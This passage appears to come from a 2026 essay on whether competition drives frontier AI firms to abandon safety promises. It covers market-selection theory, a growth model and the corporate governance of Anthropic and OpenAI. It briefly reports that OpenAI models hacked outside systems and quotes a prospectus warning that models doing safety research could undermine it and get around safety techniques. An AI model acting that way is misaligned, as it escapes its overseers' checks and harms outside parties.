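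In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents such measures as a first step toward legislation that would include speed limits for every frontier firm. He argues that they also support a race to the top, in which a successful, careful firm pushes others to copy it. OpenAI's adoption of embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic fits that account, although both companies had already agreed to use outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House accord in September. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to do the same, and he considers even its best practices woefully inadequate.

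### Promises that held

Anthropic kept several promises besides the one about evaluators. In May 2025 it applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised reports on the danger of sabotage by more capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6. It also refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours, according to Axios.

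Most of the promises that held required a company to publish something, run tests or give outsiders access. The promises that firms weakened, or interpreted in ways that avoided them, were often ones that could have kept a model off the market. The clearest exception is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, in which it knowingly lost a large customer. But that customer was a small part of its business, and a pause in development would affect all of it.

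This pattern does not by itself prove that competition was to blame, because a monopolist would also dislike a promise that stopped it from selling its best product.

### Competition and the other explanations

The best evidence that competition drove these changes is the firms' own statements. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy cites competition as the main reason for the change, and OpenAI's clause applies only when a rival has acted first. These statements may be sincere, but they also serve the firms' interests, because blaming rivals sounds better than citing revenue and supports their case for regulation that covers everyone.

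Immature testing also contributed. In 2023 nobody knew how to measure some of the abilities that the first policies named, and a company can't easily keep a rule when it can't tell whether the rule applies. But this explains why a company would rewrite its tests better than it explains why it would drop the promise to stop. A firm whose only problem was poor measurement could have kept that promise and assumed the worst whenever the tests were unclear, as Anthropic did in May 2025. By 2026, poor measurement and competition together made that approach hard to sustain, because assuming the worst would have meant slowing down while rivals did not.

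Politics explains some of the timing. The companies made their first promises when the Biden administration seemed likely to regulate them, and the threat of regulation faded after Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. If the fading threat was the main cause, firms should have loosened their promises at about the same time whether or not they faced close rivals, and several did so that spring. Politics also helps to explain why companies promised more in the fall of 2026, as public alarm grew and Congress prepared new laws. Competition alone cannot explain that change, because the race had not eased.

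Executives had also learned more about the danger by then. Amodei gives the attack on Hugging Face as one reason he changed his mind. But information does not always lead to caution. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had disregarded internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Either they did not believe the warnings, or they believed them and judged that the company would lose too much by acting on them. Only the second explanation would be evidence that incentives were the problem.

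California's SB 53 may have given firms a further reason to promise less. Before it took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with it and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimize the company's legal obligations. Any lawyer would probably have advised Anthropic to do this even if it had no competitors, since a company can be fined for breaking a promise in the document it files.

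Internal records would be the best evidence for telling these causes apart. If the old rule was about to block a particular model when a firm changed it, and staff were discussing a rival's launch at the time, competition would be the likely explanation. If the firm had no such model, and outside experts with the same data agreed that the rule was badly designed, better information would be the more likely explanation. Comparing how firms behave when they are well ahead with how they behave in a close race would also help. If a firm with a clear lead still refused to wait, the cause would be that it bears so little of the harm, and removing its rivals would not fix that.

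Anthropic's delay may soon provide some of this evidence. The company plans to begin pretraining in January 2027. If a competitor releases a clearly better model before then and Anthropic still waits to finish its security work, that would count against the claim that competition defeats every expensive precaution. If Anthropic starts on schedule with that work unfinished, METR's six evaluators should be well placed to notice.

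## Whether the market removes cautious developers

Critics of private stewardship argue that a company's reasons for delaying its models, however good, hardly matter in the long run. Customers and investors decide which firms grow, so if caution slows growth, careful firms will end up with a small share of the industry.

### Survival without good intentions

Economists usually assume that firms maximize profits, although no manager knows enough about the future to do so. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could do without this assumption, because firms that make money, whether through skill, habit or luck, survive and the rest fail.

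In Alchian's illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. Anyone who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be traveling. If the gasoline stations moved to another road, different travelers would get through, even if nobody changed course.

Alchian also pointed out that a firm only has to be better than its actual competitors. A cautious AI company can therefore survive as long as its rivals are equally cautious. But the more uncertain a business is, the more likely it is that its profits will go to bold and lucky people rather than careful ones, and few are as uncertain as frontier AI.

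The economist Milton Friedman similarly argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that a business will prosper and expand if it acts as a profit maximizer would, whatever its reasons. (He is not the Friedman who proposed shared residual liability.) Any other business will lose resources and can survive only if outsiders keep supplying more.

A market that selects for profit can favor firms that ignore the risks they impose on others, so neither argument implies that the surviving firms are good for society.

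### Two firms over five years

Suppose two AI firms each earn $10 billion a year. The careless one doubles its revenue every year. The cautious one tests for longer and releases later, so its growth factor is 20 percent smaller, or 1.6. After five years their revenues are:

- for the careless firm, $10 billion × 2⁵ = $320 billion
- for the cautious firm, $10 billion × 1.6⁵ = $105 billion

The cautious firm's share of the market has fallen from a half to a quarter, even though the firm has grown more than tenfold and would look very successful. After another five years, its share would be about a tenth.

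The 20 percent handicap is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the cautious firm matched its rival except for a single six-week delay, it would end up with 48 percent of the market. If it lost six weeks every year, it would have 40 percent after five years.

Carelessness might also ruin the careless firm. Suppose it has a 5 percent chance each year of an accident that puts it out of business and leaves the cautious firm unharmed. It then has a 77 percent chance of surviving the five years and still holding three-quarters of the market. Even if the cautious firm takes over the whole market whenever its rival fails, its expected share after five years is only about 42 percent.

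If there is one careless firm and one cautious firm, an accident will eventually ruin the careless one, more likely than not within 14 years. In an industry with many firms and separate accidents, careless firms as a group could lose 5 percent of their members each year and still grow by a factor of 1.9, against 1.6 for the cautious firms. Accidents would have to ruin a fifth of the careless firms every year to cancel this advantage. Frontier AI has only a few firms, so a single accident could change the market a great deal, but it might not happen for more than a decade.

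A catastrophe that kills everyone does not select for cautious firms, because selection works by changing the mix of survivors and there would be none. If the accident with a 5 percent chance of happening each year would kill the owners, staff and customers of both firms, there is a 23 percent chance that no market will exist after five years. If the market does still exist, the careless firm has three-quarters of it, the same share it would have had without the danger. Smaller disasters can also fail to select for caution if they hurt every developer equally, for example by leading the government to restrict them all.

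### When selection fails

Milton Friedman's argument holds only under certain conditions. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) reports that Winter tried to identify them in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964). At a minimum, profitable firms must grow faster than others, and firms must keep the same habits long enough for those habits to affect whether they grow or shrink.

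Winter and Richard Nelson later pointed out that the most profitable way to run a business can change with market conditions. Caution may lose money while customers ignore a danger and make money after an accident or a strict new law, but by then few careful firms may remain.

*Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) tests the selection argument with two kinds of model. In the first, firms can expand only by reinvesting what they earn. Under fairly general conditions, firms that maximize profits drive out less profitable rivals whose owners are equally patient. But more patient owners can make up for lower returns by reinvesting more. In a simple case, a firm whose returns are 20 percent smaller can keep up if its owners reinvest everything while its rival's owners take out a fifth. This probably does little to help a cautious AI developer, because frontier firms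 already put so much of their money into growth.

In the second kind of model, firms can also raise money from investors. If every investor judged firms correctly, nobody would fund the less profitable ones. But when investors disagree, those who are mistaken may grow richer and keep less profitable firms in business indefinitely. Investors who overestimate how much customers will pay for safety could therefore sustain a cautious AI developer, and investors who underestimate the danger could sustain a reckless one.

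Milton Friedman's exception for firms with outside support covers many frontier AI developers. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before its share sale, and Google and Meta can fund their AI work with advertising revenue. For now, none of these firms has to survive on AI revenue alone.

### When competition changes the firm instead

Competition can make cautious firms less cautious without driving them out of the market. In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) considers a business owner who wants to behave ethically but will pay less for it as the business becomes poorer. If a competitor cuts its costs by employing children or bribing customs officials, prices fall and so does the honest owner's income. The owner then becomes more willing to do the same. Shleifer argues that people often blame greed for conduct that competition has spread.

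By this reasoning, appeals to conscience work best on firms with money to spare. Nike's brand earns it extra profits, so protesters can persuade it not to use child labor, but a subcontractor that barely breaks even may not survive without it. Among AI developers, Alphabet and Meta should be best able to afford caution, though they won't necessarily choose it.

Shleifer is optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical conduct and enforce their laws better. This hope is reasonable for child labor, which a country can abolish a generation later, but much less reassuring for a technology that might cause an irreversible disaster in the meantime.

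Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, find that fiercer competition often doesn't change how ethically firms behave. Suppose a safeguard makes a chatbot refuse more requests, which lowers the value of a subscription to customers by $2 a month. The developer can keep them all by cutting its price by $2. It will do this if it values the extra safety at more than $2 a month per subscriber, however many competitors it has. Under tougher competition, a firm would lose more customers by being careful but would also lose less profit on each one, and in the model the two effects cancel.

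The exception is a firm whose ethical choices cost more than its profit margin. If competition has reduced a developer's margin to $1, the developer can't cut its price by $2 without losing money. The most ethical firms then have to copy their rivals to break even. Dewatripont and Tirole suggest protecting those firms instead of weakening competition generally.

Their result also depends on the cost of good conduct rising in proportion to sales. That may be true of a filter that refuses some requests, but a firm has to pay for a six-month delay or a large research program before it knows how many customers it will have. The result therefore has little bearing on the precautions that would slow the race.

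### How selection could work in AI

Funding for computing power is probably the most important way the market could remove cautious developers. A frontier firm has to reserve chips and data centers well before it knows what its next model will earn, and investors will give more money to a firm they expect to win. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's amended prospectus that it had $895.4 billion of computing commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power. A company with commitments this large has to keep growing, and every delay makes that harder.

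Customers can also punish a firm that falls behind. Anthropic's revenue grew about 45 percent from the second quarter to the third, which Mowshowitz considered poor by the company's standards. He thinks it lost ground because users disliked several of its models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The slowdown had nothing to do with caution, but a company that fell behind because of extra testing would probably suffer similarly. But a firm that can grow by 45 percent in a bad quarter can withstand some mistakes, and presumably the delays from some precautions.

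A leading firm may recruit more easily, because talented researchers often want to work with the best models and because its shares may be worth more.

AI that speeds up AI research could strengthen all these effects. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Code volume is a crude measure of progress, and much of the code may be unimportant. But if better models make research faster, a leader's growth factor will rise as it pulls ahead. The earlier example kept both firms' growth factors fixed, so the cautious firm would then lose share faster than the example suggests.

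Finally, shareholders may replace cautious managers. Shleifer describes how companies in the 1990s technology bubble competed to hire executives who could persuade investors to expect rapid growth. A high share price made it cheaper to raise money and buy other companies, while companies with low share prices risked being bought. An AI executive who promises faster progress may likewise attract more capital than one who promises delays. This pressure is weak at Anthropic, whose founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

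### What Anthropic told prospective shareholders

Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence that the company fears being left behind. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will lose to its rivals unless it can "close the loop" by building AI agents that can design and train their own successors.

A risk warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the company would lose. A prospectus is also an advertisement, and investors may find a company more exciting if it expects its product to start improving itself. Still, the warning matters if managers believe it, because a firm that expects to lose unless it automates research will hurry to do so.

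The same document describes how this could make the company less safe. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with bad aims could therefore undermine the work meant to detect them. The company also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

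According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), Anthropic amended its prospectus in early November to add that capabilities may improve faster than the company can develop and check its safeguards. Anthropic also admitted in the amended prospectus that it had once been slow to notice that its research had sped up a great deal.

Anthropic says it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes possible. It was considering writing this into its safety policy. Market competition would make such a promise very hard to keep. If people became the slowest part of the research process, a rival that removed them would improve its models faster, and Anthropic would have to accept a growing disadvantage or abandon the promise.

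The company seems unwilling to accept such a disadvantage for long. In June 2026 it supported a pause in AI development, but only if several well-resourced frontier developers in different countries would "agree to stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026).

### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

Careful people who believe that competition determines which developers survive may conclude that they should join the race. On this view, if powerful AI is coming anyway, refusing to build it only leaves the work, and the influence that comes with it, to people who care less about safety.

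Dewatripont and Tirole call this the replacement logic and find it in many trades. Arms dealers say a dictator will buy weapons elsewhere, and farmers say that if they stopped keeping animals in cages, shops would import cheaper meat from farms that treat animals worse. People often use the argument as an excuse, but sometimes it is true, as when Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms and OpenAI had its own deal within hours.

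The argument for staying in the market depends on how likely a careless firm is to replace a careful one that leaves. Suppose the careful firm would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and its careless replacement would have a 2 percent chance. If replacement is certain, the careful firm halves the danger by staying. If the chance of replacement is only 40 percent, leaving would lower the expected danger from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, so staying makes things worse. In this example, staying reduces the danger only if the chance of replacement is above 50 percent.

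Another firm can take over a contract more easily than it can replace a frontier developer, which brings its own money and ideas and shows competitors what is possible.

Critics add that a careful entrant usually adds to the number of firms instead of replacing one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which continued without them, so their departure created another competitor. In Gan's model, going from two racing labs to three raises the probability of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. The third lab would have to cut that risk by about three-tenths, through its research or its influence on the others, to offset the effect of its entry.

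Anthropic's defenders can reply that Google, Meta and Elon Musk had their own reasons to build frontier AI, so the race would have been crowded anyway. They can also point to Anthropic's safety practices that other companies have copied. Both sides have to guess how many competitors there would have been without Anthropic and how they would have behaved.

Another weakness of the argument is that anyone can use it. Musk gave much the same reason for entering the race, and several founders can each believe they are the responsible one. It is also a better reason to enter the race than to lead it. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a leader that releases a dangerous model cannot say that the public would have faced the same danger anyway, because waiting could give everyone up to three more months to prepare.

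### Whether Anthropic's success refutes the argument

The strongest evidence against the selection argument is that a company founded for safety is ahead of its competitors. In *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for overall capability in November 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Anthropic has also survived at least one expensive refusal, in a dispute with the Defense Department. Nolan reports that President Trump told all federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology because of the dispute. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but in September an appeals court upheld the department's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. Two months later, Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record.

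None of the five leading American developers, cautious or careless, has gone out of business, though xAI is now part of SpaceX. This contradicts the simplest version of the argument, in which any firm that puts a principle ahead of a sale soon disappears. Max Tegmark complained to Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives", which is closer to Shleifer's account than to Alchian's.

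These firms may also have faced little market pressure so far. At the end of June, Anthropic had enough cash to cover 58 years of operating losses at its third-quarter rate. But its computing commitments are nearly seven times that cash, so it could not go anywhere near that long without growing.

One firm's success is also weak evidence of whether caution helps or hurts. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until the early winner loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by chance. Anyone who studied only those pairs might credit the leaders with skill. Anthropic may lead because of its caution, in spite of it, or for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as its early work on coding.

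Anthropic was willing to lose the Defense Department as a customer, but not to keep a promise that could have stopped its research. According to the website The State of AI, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. This supports a narrower version of the selection argument, in which a cautious firm can survive at the frontier only if it also races.

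The founders' own beliefs could explain the same behavior. If they think someone worse will win unless they stay ahead, they will race even when the market would let them slow down.

A firm that refused to race might still survive. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by moving into niches. A cautious AI developer could similarly sell reliable but less powerful models to hospitals or banks. It could be quite profitable, but it would have little influence over how fast other developers went.

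No frontier firm has yet accepted a handicap close to 20 percent year after year, so nobody knows whether one could do so and stay at the frontier. Anthropic's six-week delay is far smaller. Other firms will draw their own lessons from Anthropic's success. Alchian expected businesses to copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, without knowing what caused the success. OpenAI has already followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators, but competitors can just as easily conclude that they need $895 billion of computing power.

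## Founders' missions and the corporate structures meant to protect them

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their mission comes before profit, and both have unusual corporate structures meant to keep it that way. Defenders argue that if those structures work, the economics of profit-seeking firms does not apply to two of the leading developers. Whether the structures work depends largely on who holds the votes, who can sue and who can change the rules.

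### Why a firm might tie its own hands

The law professor Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that nonprofits are useful where customers cannot check what they are paying for. Someone who pays a charity to feed people overseas never sees the meals, and the owners of an ordinary company could provide fewer meals and keep the difference. A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it, so they have less to gain by cheating. The safety of an AI model is also hard for outsiders to check. But unlike donors, who can choose another charity, most people at risk from AI never chose a developer.

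The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued more broadly in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders care about more than money, and that a company can often prevent harm more cheaply than its shareholders could repair it. Shareholders could spend their dividends on removing coal pollution from the air, for example, but not burning the coal would be cheaper. Repair might be impossible after an AI catastrophe.

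Hart and Zingales also explained how a listed company can lose such aims, a process they called amoral drift. Suppose a careful company's shares are worth $100 each, and a bidder who plans to cut safety offers $110. Every shareholder would give up $30 a share to prevent the harm, so they would refuse the bid if they decided together. But someone who owns a millionth of the company knows that their decision will almost certainly not affect the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and take the extra $10. Managers who expect this may cut safety themselves before anyone bids, to keep their jobs.

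Founders can protect a company's mission by writing it into the charter, giving some shares more votes than others, or setting up a board like a charitable foundation's. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that all three take power from ordinary shareholders.

### Public benefit corporations

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. Musk bid so far above the company's apparent value that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed more than the price, because Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests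 of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public purpose.

The people affected cannot sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Only shareholders can, and at a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also won't overrule directors who decide with care and have no conflict of interest. The law therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but rarely requires them to. Directors of ordinary companies have much of the same freedom.

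A public benefit corporation can become an ordinary one. Delaware used to require a two-thirds vote of the shares for this, but since 2020 the board can by default propose the change and a simple majority can approve it. The listed companies that have tried the form, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are much smaller than the AI developers, so they offer little guidance on what directors would do if safety cost tens of billions of dollars.

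### OpenAI's nonprofit and its profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no shareholders, and its board owed its duties to the charitable purpose. Under Delaware law, only the directors and the attorney general, not donors, could sue to enforce those duties.

The founders came to believe that they could not compete without far more capital. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control, and investors agreed to cap their profits at no more than 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023, so at the highest multiple it could have made $1.3 trillion. A 27 percent stake in OpenAI is now worth about $340 billion, so the cap would not have cost Microsoft anything yet. But it would have reduced what investors could gain if OpenAI won the AI race outright, and few other mechanisms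 do that.

OpenAI dropped its profit cap in 2025. In December 2024, it had announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit held a "significant" stake. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control, and it completed the change in October 2025. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares with no limit on profit.

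The attorneys general obtained conditions that go well beyond the law on public benefit corporations. Delaware's Kathy Jennings announced that directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. A committee of the nonprofit can order safeguards and stop a release. An elected official with no shares in the company can enforce these terms, which makes them stronger on paper than anything at Anthropic. But officials can also agree to relax them. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask for this if its structure made it harder to sell shares at a good price.

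The nonprofit also has a large financial interest in the business it supervises. If it still owns 26 percent, its stake is worth about $325 billion. The more the business earns, the more the nonprofit can spend on good causes, so its directors might want a higher share price for charitable reasons.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
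|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9 percent of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

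The trust has up to five members, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and whose job is to keep the company to its purpose. They serve one-year terms, can renew them without limit, and choose their own successors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

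The trust's majority on the board is less secure than it sounds. The trust alone chooses three of the seven directors, and the founders choose another three through the general vote, which they control. The trust nominates the seventh, but a board committee has to consent, and Ortutay reports that the founders will probably control that committee. So in a dispute between the trust and the founders, the deciding vote could belong to a director both sides had accepted.

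According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees also have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they disliked a decision to release a model, they could advise against it and eventually replace some directors, but the model might already be in use by then.

The founders' power has limits too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of them cannot agree, their 50.1 percent splits the same way as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears if the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust would then share power only with public shareholders, who could never elect more than a minority of the board.

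Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $21 billion in late November. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave each with about $4.3 billion. Few people would take extra risks to turn $4.3 billion into $8 billion, so money may matter less to the founders than to most shareholders.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Under earlier terms, a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry about the opposite danger. In a paper whose abstract appears on LexBlog, they find that only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, let self-appointed guardians of a mission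 overrule investors. They conclude that those guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of the mission.

An override is useful if the trustees behave foolishly. But most of the people who could use it own Anthropic shares, and they would be most tempted to use it when safety was about to cost them a lot of money. The trust also has little protection against lax trustees. Under the terms that Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023, the company and some long-standing shareholders could sue the trustees. Shareholders might sue over lost profits, but they would be unlikely to sue because the trustees had allowed the release of a profitable and dangerous model.

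### Drift toward profit

Hart and Zingales worried mainly about a bidder buying out scattered shareholders. Such a bidder could not take control of Anthropic today, because a buyer of every Class A share would still have a minority of the general vote and no say over the trust's seats. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that AI companies have guarded against the wrong people, because the greater pressure comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold valuable shares and also provide something the company cannot do without.

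AI start-ups need scarce engineers and computing power long before they can pay for them in cash, so they pay partly in shares, which creates superstakeholders. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, nearly tripling the value of its employees' holdings. The nonprofit board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 did not answer to shareholders, but employees and Microsoft had the means to cripple the company, and he was back within days. The chapter describes its account of motives as speculation, and employees may have wanted Altman back for reasons other than money.

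OpenAI's structure has also changed in the direction the theory predicts. It relied on donations in 2015, accepted investment with capped returns in 2019, removed the cap in 2025 and now plans to list its shares. Its need for capital helps explain each step. OpenAI can fairly reply that a charity funded by donations would have dropped out of frontier research without protecting anyone.

Anthropic's suppliers have little formal power over it. Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent, both in nonvoting shares. But Zinner describes contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on the suppliers' financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, can lend Anthropic money to pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of its shares in November. No public evidence shows that a supplier has used such a contract to press Anthropic to move faster.

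For now, money alone gives them limited leverage. Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts in the twelve months from October 2026, but it kept about $117 billion from its share sales, on top of the cash it already had. It could probably go against a lender's wishes this year, though it would have more trouble replacing a chip supplier.

Foundations own many Danish firms, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk. Research by Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2021) suggests that such firms can make good profits while keeping to a mission, especially if the foundation's directors stay somewhat separate from the firm's managers. That is encouraging, but a brewer does not need hundreds of billions of dollars of new capital to keep up with its competitors, as an AI developer may.

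### What a mission leaves unchanged

A mission can make a firm count harm to outsiders, but it does not make rivals slow down. Gan's model of three labs shows how much each effect matters. Suppose each lab is worth $900 billion and a catastrophe would do $5 trillion of damage. With Gan's figures, one month's delay costs a lab about $25 billion, and a lab that delays alone achieves only a third of the safety gain from a delay by all three. It will therefore wait only if a month's delay by all three would cut the total hazard by more than:

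- 8.3 percent, if it counts only its own $900 billion
- 1.5 percent, if it counts the full $5 trillion

A sincere mission thus greatly changes what a lab is willing to do. But the second figure is still about six times the hurdle under a common rule, and it applies only to the lab with the mission. Gan found that restraint by one lab achieves far less than a common rule would.

In Tan's model of the last stage of a race, a mission may not help at all, because a risk that the rival would take anyway doesn't affect the choice of even a firm that counts everyone's losses. For much the same reason, Anthropic gave up its promise to stop. Its trust and public benefit form were already in place and did not prevent the change.

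### When a mission makes a founder race harder

Founders may also believe that the world will be better off if they build powerful AI first. Suppose the founders who count the full $5 trillion think that their winning instead of a rival would be worth another $15 trillion to humanity. They would then count each month of delay as a $275 billion loss. They would count a catastrophe as a $10 trillion loss, because it would also take away their one-in-three chance of the $15 trillion. Their hurdle would return to about 8.3 percent, so they would race as hard as a firm that cares only about money. If they valued winning more, they would race harder.

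Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result. With five teams, µ = 2 and no information about skill, the probability of disaster is 60 percent if the teams think losing is as bad as a disaster. It falls to 20 percent if they think losing is half as bad, and to zero if they think it is two-fifths as bad. Founders who are convinced that a rival's victory would ruin the world are therefore dangerous even if they are unselfish.

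Rivals can also buy off a profit-maximizing firm more easily than one led by a founder with a mission. Tan proposes guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize, and a merger could do the same for shareholders. But a founder who wants to be the one who builds AI, or who trusts nobody else to build it, would not accept money instead.

This motive was present when OpenAI began. In a 2015 email to Musk, later made public in their legal dispute, Altman doubted that anyone could stop AI and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI to build AI in a way they considered safer. This history doesn't prove that the founders would have moved more slowly if they had wanted only money, since Google and Meta are racing too without a comparable mission.

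### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

To counter race incentives, OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

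A firm that meant this promise would have much less reason to cut corners, since it would not mind losing to a careful rival. The promise could also reduce the number of competitors, which makes the race less dangerous in Gan's model, though OpenAI's help might speed up the leader.

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause. The nearest thing to it happened in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman reportedly asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. He declined, and most of those directors soon left.

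Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, since it says safety is its purpose and its model led an independent ranking in November 2026. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough, how close it is to AGI and whether it is ahead. When the leading firms are only a few months apart, each can plausibly say it might still reach AGI first. The clause is therefore least likely to apply in a close race, when it would do the most good.

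OpenAI would also have to explain the decision to its investors, and antitrust regulators might object to two leading competitors working together. The 2025 conditions would help a little, because directors who treated the decision as a safety question could ignore the shareholders' losses, but nobody outside the company has an obvious way to make them do so.

### Revenue that firms say they gave up

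Anthropic's claims to have put its mission ahead of sales are the best known. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it widely. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the household name. If Claude was good enough to sell, holding it back may have been Anthropic's most expensive choice. The evidence is the company's own account, and nobody can know how many customers an early Claude would have attracted.

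In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An executive told the *Financial Times* that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, but no outsider has confirmed the amount. A loss of $200 million would be about 4 percent of that year's sales. The decision also kept Claude away from foreign competitors and pleased politicians in Washington, so it may have served the company's interests.

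Anthropic's refusal of the Defense Department's terms is better documented, because the government responded in public and the two sides went to court. Anthropic risked losing its 2025 agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million, and other customers who worked with the military.

These examples suggest that the mission affects some decisions. None of them required Anthropic to fall behind for long in developing its models, except perhaps the delay in 2022, when the company was small and the race had barely begun. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety, so that it sounds like a normal company to investors.

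The company's largest financial gifts do not slow it down. It put about 5 percent of its stock, worth some $75 billion in late November, into a fund for public benefit. The fund and the founders' pledges could do a great deal of good, but both will be worth more if the share price rises.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested before the offering that some investors might pay less for a company that had to balance their interests with those of humanity. The offering still raised a record sum, and the shares rose on the first day. Buyers may expect a careful company to earn more in the long run, or they may think the mission will cost them little.

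## Reputation and customers' demand for safety

If customers avoid developers they consider dangerous, even a firm that cares only about money has a reason to be careful. An airline whose planes crash will soon lose passengers, and defenders of private stewardship expect careless AI developers to lose business in the same way.

### Why firms stay honest

The economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) why firms often keep up the quality of their products even when no court would punish them for cutting it. A firm that secretly cuts quality saves money until its customers notice, but then loses the profit it would have made from them later. It stays honest if:

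m ÷ r > s

- m is the monthly profit on a customer.
- r is the monthly discount rate, so m ÷ r is what all the later months' profit is worth today.
- s is what the firm saves on that customer before they notice.

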